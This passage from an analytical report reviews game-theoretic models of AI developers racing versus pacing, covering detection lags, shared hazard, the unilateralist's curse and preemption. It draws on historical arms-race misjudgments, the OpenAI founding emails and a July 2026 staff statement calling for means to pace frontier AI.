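Even if developers would do better by pacing together, whether they will do it depends on a second cut-off, (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 14 percent and *β* is 4 percent, which keeps the difference at 10 percentage points, this cut-off is 7 percent a year.

| Hazard per year | What can be an equilibrium | What both developers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing |
| 5% to 7% | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
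| Above 7% | Pacing | Pacing |

Below 5 percent, both developers race, and each earns more than it would if both held back. The race is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to slow down would fail because neither developer wants one.

Pacing can last when the hazard is above 5 percent. If one developer cheats, its rival sees it accelerate and starts racing too, so the cheater cannot keep the gains of racing alone as it would in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It gets the value of a joint race, which at these hazards is lower than the value of pacing. The threat to race is credible between 5 and 7 percent because racing is itself an equilibrium there, meaning that neither developer gains by slowing down alone once both are racing.

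Two developers can keep racing even when both know that joint pacing would be better. At a hazard of 6 percent, joint pacing is worth 10 and joint racing 9.1. But a developer that is level with a rival committed to racing cannot get the higher payoff by slowing down alone, because the rival's systems would keep the danger the same while the developer's own profits fell behind.

A developer with a lead can do slightly more, since it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up. Each year it does this, it avoids a 6 percent hazard but gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, or 7 percent, in growth, so it races instead. It would lose only 5 percent if both developers slowed down, because the rival's restraint would offset part of the loss. If the hazard were above 7 percent, the leader would slow down even against a rival that never does, so racing in every situation would no longer be an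 equilibrium.

The difference in payoff between pacing and racing can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard rises with distance, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes the race gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. A leader that saw even a modest chance of its rival pacing too could easily choose to pace.

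As in the stag hunt, the payoffs alone do not determine which path developers take in the middle region, but they do determine how the region moves. If safety research sped up so that *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cut-offs would fall to 2 and 2.8 percent, and at a hazard of 6 percent, well above both, only pacing would survive. The cut-offs fall because developers who wait for safety research give up less growth when it is faster.

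Whether developers pace also depends on where they start. If the frontier is already above the threshold, pacing requires both developers to stop completely until safety catches up, while profits stay flat and the hazard continues. The numbers above imply that they would wait at most about 11 months at a hazard of 6 percent, and a little over three years at 10 percent. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing, even though they would have kept to the threshold had they started there. A forecast of whether developers will pace therefore needs an estimate of how far they have already overshot the threshold, which is at least as hard to obtain as an estimate of the hazard.

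### Hidden capabilities

The threat that supports pacing works only if a developer can see its rival accelerate. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a system and deploying it, and assume that the rival learns of the system only when it is deployed. A developer can then race in secret for *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Once its rival finds out and starts to race, both move at full speed, so the lead never closes.

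With the same growth rates and a hazard of 6 percent, cheating is worth 9.1 if the rival sees it at once, while honest pacing is worth 10. The value of cheating rises towards 11.1 as the detection lag gets longer, and exceeds 10 once the lag is more than about 6.6 years. At a hazard of 5.2 percent, just above the lower cut-off, pacing can't last if the lag is more than about one year. Pacing can last with any lag when the hazard is above the upper cut-off, and never lasts when it is below the lower one.

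The example behind these limits has profits growing by 10 percent a year, which is slow for the AI industry. At that rate, the limits look long compared with the months for which AI companies keep systems in-house. If growth, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, as they might in a takeoff, the limits would shrink to about eight months and five weeks, respectively. Secrecy that does little harm in an ordinary market could then break an agreement.

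Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. They also assume that a hidden system is harmless until its developer releases it. This simplifies the model but leaves out the risk that a company will lose control of a system it uses only in-house. Including that risk would add a second disadvantage of secrecy to the calculation above.

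*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, studies developers that cannot restart once they stop and that learn of each other's stop after a random delay. During the delay, the first to stop loses ground to a rival that is still advancing and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. With the same *r*, *α* and *β*, and a hazard of 15 percent for as long as anyone advances, stopping together is worth 6.7 years of profit and racing forever is worth 5. Stopping first is worth more than racing forever only if the news takes less than about 2.4 years to arrive on average. Fudenberg and Koh show that with slower news there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if the other did.

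When developers can detect sooner whether a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer, but they also lose less by waiting to stop second. If they are only moderately sure that a rival is willing to stop at all, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for proof, which removes the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Still faster detection restores it. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that every gain in transparency makes restraint more likely.

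### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Fudenberg and Koh show when a race is possible, but not how much of its speed comes from the prize and how much from the danger that developers impose on each other. The economist Li Gan tries to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), and gives numbers for a takeoff.

In one model, three equal developers divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and each developer chooses the share for capability research, which determines how many months its takeoff lasts. A slower takeoff means more months of exposure to dangerous systems, but also more safety knowledge by the time the strongest ones exist. Each developer's systems produce a third of the industry's hazard, and a catastrophe wipes out all three companies.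 If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a certain value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, and a one-year lead over two level rivals raises it from 33 to 55 percent.

The central quantity, the value of a month, is how much hazard the industry would avoid if all three developers took a month longer. Under a rule that binds everyone, a month's delay doesn't change the odds of winning the prize, so the only loss comes from waiting longer for the payoff. Gan puts that loss at 0.25 percent. Such a rule would therefore keep slowing the industry down until another month's delay would avoid less hazard than that.

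A developer that delays alone for a month loses the same 0.25 percent. Its chance of the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which loses it another 2.5 percent because the prize is worth 1.5 times everything the developer can expect to end up with. Its delay removes only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three, because the others keep to their schedules. The delay also protects those two rivals, but the developer gets nothing for that (the hazard externality). So it will accept the month only if the value of a month is above 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the figure for the common rule.

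The next table shows the effect of removing each of the two forces. Without the contest, a random developer wins the prize, regardless of the order of arrival. Removing the externality makes each developer take full account of the danger it creates.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
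| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, so neither alone produces anything close to the full race. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives every private reason for speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. The share of the risk attributed to each force therefore depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent. Gan averages the two figures and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

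Under the common rule, the research share is 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt and more radical than the word "pacing" suggests. Capability still advances because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. The last row of the table is a better guide to a politically modest rule. With at most a year of extra time, the chance of catastrophe falls to 47 percent, which is a large improvement but still appallingly high.

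### Restraint by one developer, open publication and audits

If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule and the others choose their own levels, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the developer's own cut, which almost removes one of three sources of danger. Even if the rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent.

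Milder restraint has a smaller effect. If one developer cuts its share to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent, whereas a common rule at 10 percent would lower the risk to 52 percent. Gan shows that rivals respond to a very small cut by slowing down if the prize is more than three times the value that each developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is less. In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful that rivals would follow a credible commitment to caution. Gan's result does not contradict them, but it suggests that the effect could be small and that its direction depends on a ratio nobody has measured.

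Open publication does much better in the model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too. If one developer sped up its research, it would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had sped up, and would add a third as much danger. Each developer would then face the same ratio of benefit to danger as the industry, so it would choose the pace set by the common rule without enforcement.

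In the model, sharing dangerous research slows development, contrary to the common intuition, because publication takes away the private reward for doing the research. Real releases would fall short of this, as Gan points out. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, developers would compete again over research outside the shared pool, and published findings would reach foreign rivals, which the model omits. The third problem seems the most serious, because fear of China is a large part of the political case against slowing down.

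Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer would still gain as much as before from going faster. Audits could help by pushing developers to do more safety research. But when Gan doubles the safety share to 10 percent, racing developers raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the risk falls only to 67.5 percent. At a safety share of 25 percent, they raise capability research to 75 percent, and the risk falls to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

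The size of that rebound is questionable. A developer that spends 25 percent on safety and 75 percent on capability has nothing left for serving customers. This is possible in the model only because the payoffs leave out revenue, and an actual company would run out of money. The direction of the effect is more believable, since safer development does make speed less risky. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead of more plentiful, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain in safety.

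### Inputs, and where the model fails to fit

The 18 months and the 75 percent in Gan's paper are inputs taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation by a group of forecasters. The proposals express high uncertainty about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and offer the figures "for the sake of example". The assumption of three companies comes from the same passage, as does an estimate that strict regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent.

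| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 18-month takeoff, 75% risk at full speed, three companies | Forecasters' example |
| 40% risk under regulation | Forecasters' example, which Gan applies to a 12-month pause |
| Productivity of safety research | Fitted to reproduce the 40% |
| Computing power doubles every six months; size of the prize | Assumed |
| 50% of computing power for capability research in a race | Imposed |
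| How much a head start improves the odds | Fitted to reproduce the 50% |

The last two rows matter most. Gan imposed the speed of the race and chose the market reward for a lead that would explain it, rather than observing the reward and deriving the speed. His finding that discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain such a race without a strong contest is therefore an inference from the numbers he imposed, not a measurement of the AI industry. It is still informative because anyone who accepts those numbers has to accept the inference.

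The results for the common rule follow from the model and hold up fairly well when its assumptions change. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and the risk falls to 4 percent. The division of responsibility for the race between the prize and the externality is less stable. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and the prize's average share over both orders of removal falls to 44 percent, so the externality explains more of the race than the prize does.

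The model cannot be fitted if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because no reward for a head start then makes 50 percent a stable choice. At that speed, danger accumulates so quickly that time spent at each level of capability is harmful in itself, and developers would do better by going almost as slowly or as fast as they can. The median forecasts Gan cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so a takeoff this short is plausible. If the head start keeps its baseline value, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capability research.

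The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the externality are then enough to push developers past the 50 percent mark without the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But if the full-speed risk is in that range, the model implies that developers would race even without a prize for arriving first.

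### Can restraint be voluntary?

The two papers appear to disagree about whether developers can sustain a common pace voluntarily. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers can pace themselves indefinitely without a law or contract if the hazard is high enough and they find out soon enough when the other cheats. Gan says a voluntary pledge to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

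The disagreement comes largely from what the developers can do after someone breaks the pledge. Each of Gan's developers chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so nobody can punish a cheat. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can respond by racing, and that prospect deters cheating. Gan acknowledges that the result might change if developers could adjust their strategies over time and see each other's leads. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that developers can respond to each other is closer to how AI companies behave. But a company can see a rival's products much more easily than the share of computing power the rival spends on research, which is what Gan's pledge would cover. Punishment is also simpler with two developers than with five, where racing against one cheat means also racing against three others that kept the pledge.

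The papers also disagree about what a developer achieves by slowing down if nobody follows its example. Gan adds up the danger from all three developers, so one that slows down removes a modest part of the total even if the others don't. Fudenberg and Koh count only the most advanced system, so a developer level with its rival achieves nothing by slowing down alone, but achieves the full benefit of pacing if the rival responds. Which is right depends on the kind of disaster. The dangers add up if every powerful system has its own chance of escaping control, but only the most advanced system matters if the main threat is the first one above some unknown level.

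A public call for pacing, like the one Amodei made in September 2026, would have almost no effect in Gan's game, because it changes neither the prize nor the danger. It could decide the outcome in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's game by changing what rivals expect each other to do. To predict the effect of such a call, a forecaster first has to judge whether the industry is in that region. That depends on the hazard, and estimates of it differ by a factor of ten or more.

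A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), brings the two approaches closer together by considering two countries that agree to pause and pay to monitor each other. In this model cheating does bring a response, and voluntary cooperation becomes possible, although mutual racing remains an equilibrium. But cooperation gets harder to sustain because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In the paper's example, the trailing country would need 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months two years later. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

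Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such deadline. If two developers can sustain pacing along the threshold today, they can sustain it in ten years, because the model's growth rates, hazard and lag never change. Gan's result depends on illustrative numbers like those in his other paper, so the exact month means little. The mechanism is harder to dismiss because it needs only growing computing power and imperfect monitoring. If an agreement has held for a year, that may be weaker evidence that it will hold for another year than it would be in most other fields.

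## How beliefs about danger and about rivals change the choice

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, as in Gan's, every developer knows the hazard. Actual developers have to estimate it, along with how safe a rival's system would be and how soon the rival will finish it. An error in any of these beliefs can start a race or keep one going, even if the payoffs never change.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

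Suppose each of five developers could build a system that would endanger everyone, and all five care only about the common good. They agree that building is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent. The true chance is 15 percent, so nobody should build. But each developer has to rely on its own estimate, and the estimates are normally distributed around the true chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

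Each developer has a 16 percent chance of estimating the risk at below 10 percent and building by mistake. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one builds is 58 percent. One estimate below 10 percent is enough for the mistake to happen, and the lowest of the five averages about 9 percent even though none of the developers is biased.

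*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The problem resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to overpay because the person who most overestimates an item's value wins it. The next table applies the formula to the five developers.

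| True risk | A single developer builds | At least one of five builds | Most of the five favour building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (should build) | 84% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 12.5% (should not) | 31% | 84% | 17% |
| 15% (should not) | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| 20% (should not) | 2% | 11% | under 0.1% |

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one actor can block something good, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If a pacing agreement would benefit everyone, and each of five developers has an 84 percent chance of recognising this, there is only a 42 percent chance that all five will sign. The errors that make dangerous systems too likely therefore also make agreements to hold back too rare.

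Most of the differences between AI companies and these five altruists make matters worse. A company also wants the prize, so it may accept a higher risk. If this raised the acceptable risk from 10 to 15 percent in the example, somebody would build 97 percent of the time. The companies' estimates of the risk are also unlikely to centre on the truth, because people who consider AI too dangerous to build seldom found companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they discuss who should vote on a risky project. People who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could would lean towards going ahead.

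Shared evidence lowers the chance that at least one developer launches by mistake. If all five relied on the same safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and that chance would fall from 58 percent to 16 percent, the same as for a single developer.

### Learning from other developers' restraint

Developers can also draw conclusions from what their rivals do. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer's choice affects the outcome only if none of the others builds. If the others would have built after a favourable safety test, and none did, all their tests must have come out badly. The post concludes that a rational developer with one favourable result should give more weight to the unfavourable results and hold back too.

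But if every developer reasoned like this, none would build, whatever their test results. Their restraint would then not be evidence of danger, so a developer could trust its own test again. In equilibrium, each developer builds only some of the time after a favourable result.

Suppose five developers each run an independent test of whether a system is beneficial or harmful. Each test is right three times in four, the system is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and wrongly building is as bad as wrongly holding back. In equilibrium, a developer with a favourable result builds 43 percent of the time.

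| How the five decide | Someone builds a harmful system | Nobody builds a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each allows for the others' reasoning | 43% | 14% |
| They follow a majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Reasoning about one another weakens the curse, but much of it remains, and voting works much better. There is some evidence that people and firms can reason about one another this way. The post cites a jury experiment in which individual jurors responded to this logic, and a study of US federal auctions in which firms corrected well for the winner's curse. But a firm that bids repeatedly finds out when it has overpaid, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from.

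A rival's restraint is evidence of how it views the danger only if it was able to build. A company without enough computing power would hold back even if it thought building was safe.

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do the full calculation, and suggested simpler remedies. One is for each actor to demand stronger evidence than it would alone. If true risks vary around 10 percent with the same 5-point spread as the errors, each of four developers should build only when its own estimate is below 5 percent. Another is to accept a majority decision while still disagreeing with it. Sharing evidence also helps, but rivals have reasons to keep theirs secret, and people often disagree even after seeing the same facts.

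All these remedies restrain mavericks, who are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone defying the majority, although they suspect the successes are remembered better than the failures.

### Why fear of a rival removes the value of waiting

According to investment theory, it is usually better to wait when a decision is irreversible and its outcome is uncertain. Suppose a firm's project will either gain 30 or lose 20, with equal odds, and a year of research would reveal which. Investing now is worth 5 on average. Waiting is worth 15 on average, minus a little for the delay, because the firm can drop the project if the research predicts a loss.

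If a rival would take the whole prize during that year, waiting is worth nothing and the firm invests now. The firm would still stay out if failure meant a large enough loss. If that loss were 40 instead of 20, investing would be worth −5, less than the zero it gets by staying out.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan removes this last restraint by assuming, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that a failure harms everyone, whoever causes it. If the firm stays out and the rival takes the same gamble, the firm still has an even chance of losing 40. Staying out is now worth −20 and investing is worth −5, so the firm prefers to invest.

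Tan's equations give the limits of the "suicide region", the range in which developers deploy AGI at an expected loss. Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the damage a disaster does to each developer. If the winner takes everything, a developer's two options are worth

deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

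The disaster term is the same for both options, so it cancels when the developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, but its expected value is positive only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. The suicide region lies between these two values.

With *π* = 0.8, *I* = 8 and *D* = 100, the region runs from *V* = 10 to *V* = 35. At *V* = 20, deploying first is worth −12 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20. If *D* rises to 300, the upper limit moves to 85 and the lower limit stays at 10. In this model, a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain.

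The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy in any case. Tan defends this by modelling a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues modelled the earlier decision about whether to start one. To test the assumption, let *h* be the chance that nobody deploys if the developer waits, and value that outcome at zero. Waiting is then worth −(1 − *h*)(1 − *π*)*D*. With *V* = 20, the developer should wait if *h* is above 40 percent when *D* = 100, or above 13 percent when *D* = 300. A worse disaster therefore strengthens the case for waiting if the rival might follow the developer's example, and the cancellation holds only when *h* is zero.

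Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Tan's about states. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses takes every precaution and can still win if its lead is large enough. The leading state can therefore reduce the risk by pausing, even if its rival keeps racing. Unlike in Tan's model, the harm from a catastrophe affects the choice between racing and pausing, and both states prefer to pause if they think losing control would be bad enough. Getting both to pause is hardest when they are almost level.

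The two models also suggest different effects for a warning incident, a harmful or alarming event caused by AI that might change developers' beliefs before a larger disaster. Tan predicts that such an incident would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs, for example by making companies deposit money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. That follows if the incident only raises estimates of *D*. If it also convinced developers that their rivals were frightened enough to stop, it would raise *h* as well and could lead developers to wait.

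### The Saviour's Trap

Both developers were equally safe in that example. Suppose instead that one thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. Going first then has an additional benefit, because it replaces the rival's more dangerous system with a safer one. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium", which equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities.

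At *D* = 100 the premium is 5, and the lowest *V* at which the developer will deploy falls from 10 to 3.75. At *D* = 300 the premium is 15, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy first even if AGI had no commercial value. The developers most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry, which Tan calls the Saviour's Trap.

A developer in this position may be right to go first, since doing so reduces the danger if its system really is safer and the rival really will deploy. But two rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Hurrying also reduces the developer's safety advantage. In Tan's model, the probability of safety rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A developer that needs two years to reach 80 percent would be at 75 percent after just under 21 months, so deploying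 a little over three months early would cancel its entire advantage over the rival.

Tan presents the trap as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the two work differently. The curse arises when developers disagree about the value of an act that would be equally good or bad whoever performed it. Developers in the trap can agree on how terrible a disaster would be, and each still thinks that it should be the one to build. This difference matters for forecasting because strong new evidence of danger would restrain the optimist who causes the curse, but could make a developer in the trap go faster.

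### Estimating a rival's progress

A developer that fears being overtaken also has to judge how advanced its rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found openness safer than secrecy unless small leads are very likely to decide the race, and their formula for the chance of winning shows why. Suppose leads matter a great deal (a decisiveness of 10), and one side lowers its safety level by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it was tied with its rival, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 percent. If it was 0.5 behind, its chance rises only from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. Openness therefore encourages corner-cutting when the race is close and discourages it when the race is lopsided.

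Besides the space race and the missile race, Emery-Xu and colleagues give two examples of rivals that did not race. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and its program set off no race because others did not know how advanced it was. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but everyone could see how far they were behind the nuclear powers, and they did not try to catch up. The examples fit the theory only loosely in places. The theory treats South Africa as close behind a capable leader, which does not describe a country with six bombs facing the superpowers well.

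Beliefs about the technology can be as important as beliefs about the rival. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this certainty made extra effort seem more likely to decide the race. Spending rose sharply, and the first test went ahead in July 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable.

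The war with Germany would also explain much of the hurry, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of certainty. But if the argument is right, exaggerated claims about how certain a technology is to arrive can make a race more dangerous. Even a state that thinks a small lead matters little might cut corners if it expects its rival to think otherwise.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two occasions on which the United States sprinted to beat a rival that had decided not to sprint. The first was the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, and the second was the rush to build intercontinental missiles.

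| | German bomb | Missile gap |
|---|---|---|
| What Americans feared | Germany, whose scientists had been first to split uranium, would get the bomb first | The Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959 |
| What was true | Germany decided against a full bomb program in June 1942 | The Soviet Union decided against a rapid build-up in 1958 and had four missiles in 1961 |
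| When the error came to light | Late 1944 | June 1961 |
| What the United States did next | Tested the bomb in July 1945 and used it in August | Went from about 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965 |

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to pursue the bomb because they were more afraid of Hitler getting it. Germany considered a crash program but gave up the idea because a bomb would have taken three or four years, other weapons needed the workers and materials, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

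Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, also kept the idea to himself until the war began. He then told colleagues. Bostrom et al. credit that decision with starting Britain's bomb project and suggest it may be a case of the unilateralist's curse. In late 1944 Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he resigned from the Manhattan Project. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist to do so, and a threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why.

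Secrecy also helped the belief in a missile gap persist. The US Army and Navy disagreed with the Air Force's predictions, but this had little effect. A new intelligence estimate exposed the error, but the government classified the estimate above Top Secret, so even many people with security clearances could not learn that they had been wrong.

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had believed in the missile gap. He had declined to join RAND's generous retirement plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. The new estimate changed his view of Soviet intentions as well as Soviet strength, because a government planning to disarm the United States with a surprise attack would have built far more than four missiles while it had the chance.

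In both cases, the United States carried on after it discovered the error. By 1945, it had a nearly finished weapon and was still at war with Japan. In the 1960s, it had a missile industry and a continuing rivalry with Moscow. Belfield thinks that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. A forecaster who expects better information to end a race should ask what else would keep it going.

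The original decisions look worse in hindsight than they were. The scientists of 1939 could not rule out a Nazi bomb, and even a small chance of one might have justified the project. Belfield accepts that they were arguably right to start. He chose his cases as warnings and does not claim that they show an overall pattern, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such errors occur. He gives further examples of overestimated rivals, including a supposed Soviet lead in bombers in the 1950s, but he also mentions a case of underestimation. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four, with a great deal of help from spies.

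The cases do show that capable people with access to secret intelligence can be wrong for years about whether they are in a race. AI companies can test each other's products, so they are more likely to be wrong about unreleased systems, or about whether a rival would stop if they stopped. The second question concerns *h*, the quantity Tan's conclusion depends on, which product tests cannot measure.

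### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December.

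Altman's reasoning and Tan's model both start from the premise that somebody will build the technology whatever one does. OpenAI's founders also meant to be more careful than others. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, so this rival, unlike the German bomb program, was real, but it was uncertain what DeepMind would do if it succeeded. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes a reply from Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher at DeepMind, who called most of what the emails said about it "absolute rubbish". He said DeepMind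 had opened its laboratories to Musk and the others, and that they had abused its openness. If he is right, visiting DeepMind did not give the founders an accurate view of its intentions, or at least did not reassure them.

Private emails are better evidence of what people believed than public statements, because the writers did not expect the public to read them. But Altman was also proposing a project to Musk, a possible backer who went on to invest $38 million, and had reason to choose an argument that would appeal to him. Musk's lawsuit, which made many of the emails public, did not settle the founders' motives either, because the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026).

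OpenAI's founding gave DeepMind a competitor to respond to. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman's warning that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to kill it. Because this is Altman's account of a rival's plan, it is better evidence of what he feared than of what DeepMind intended.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another. OpenAI says Musk wanted to own a majority of the company and be its chief executive if it adopted a for-profit structure. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that he might end up with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, a danger much like the one he had feared from DeepMind. Musk later founded another developer, xAI, and presented it as a correction to Google and OpenAI.

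## What AI developers say they believe, and how accurate they have been

A lawsuit exposed private messages between OpenAI's founders. But forecasters studying the people who run and staff AI companies in 2026 have to rely mostly on what those people choose to say in open letters, resignations, remarks to reporters and survey answers.

### The July 2026 staff statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement published on 28 July 2026, says the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. It describes "a real risk" that capabilities will then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and says society "may need the option to buy time". It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

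The signatories ask for the means to slow down, but do not yet ask anyone to slow down. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and people who put it at 60 percent could both sign this. The comments some signatories added vary accordingly. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" in which people must coordinate to survive, while Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, wrote that society might not be ready for such fast progress. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say the statement implies a more specific belief, that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be dangerous.

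A copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* from the day of publication has 1,134 names, including 267 anonymous ones. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives a total of 1,273 two days later, and the programmer Simon Willison gives 1,324 in early August. About 86 percent of those 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, so the publicity that followed added few names.

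Any estimate of the share of staff who signed is a guess, because companies seldom publish how many employees work on frontier AI. The 1,324 signatories would be 13 percent of a combined frontier staff of 10,000, or 4 percent of one of 30,000. They would be a tiny fraction of everyone at Google, Meta and Microsoft, but most of those people don't work on frontier AI. Some people who didn't sign may still have agreed. Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, which suggests that others may not have signed for fear of the consequences.

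The seniority of the signatories is more informative than their number, because many of the senior ones have a large say in research schedules. They include Amodei and Jared Kaplan at Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, and Mark Chen, chief research officer, at OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that so much agreement among staff of different companies was "striking". But signing did not commit them to anything, and a leader who wanted to keep racing lost little by asking a government to prepare for a slowdown.

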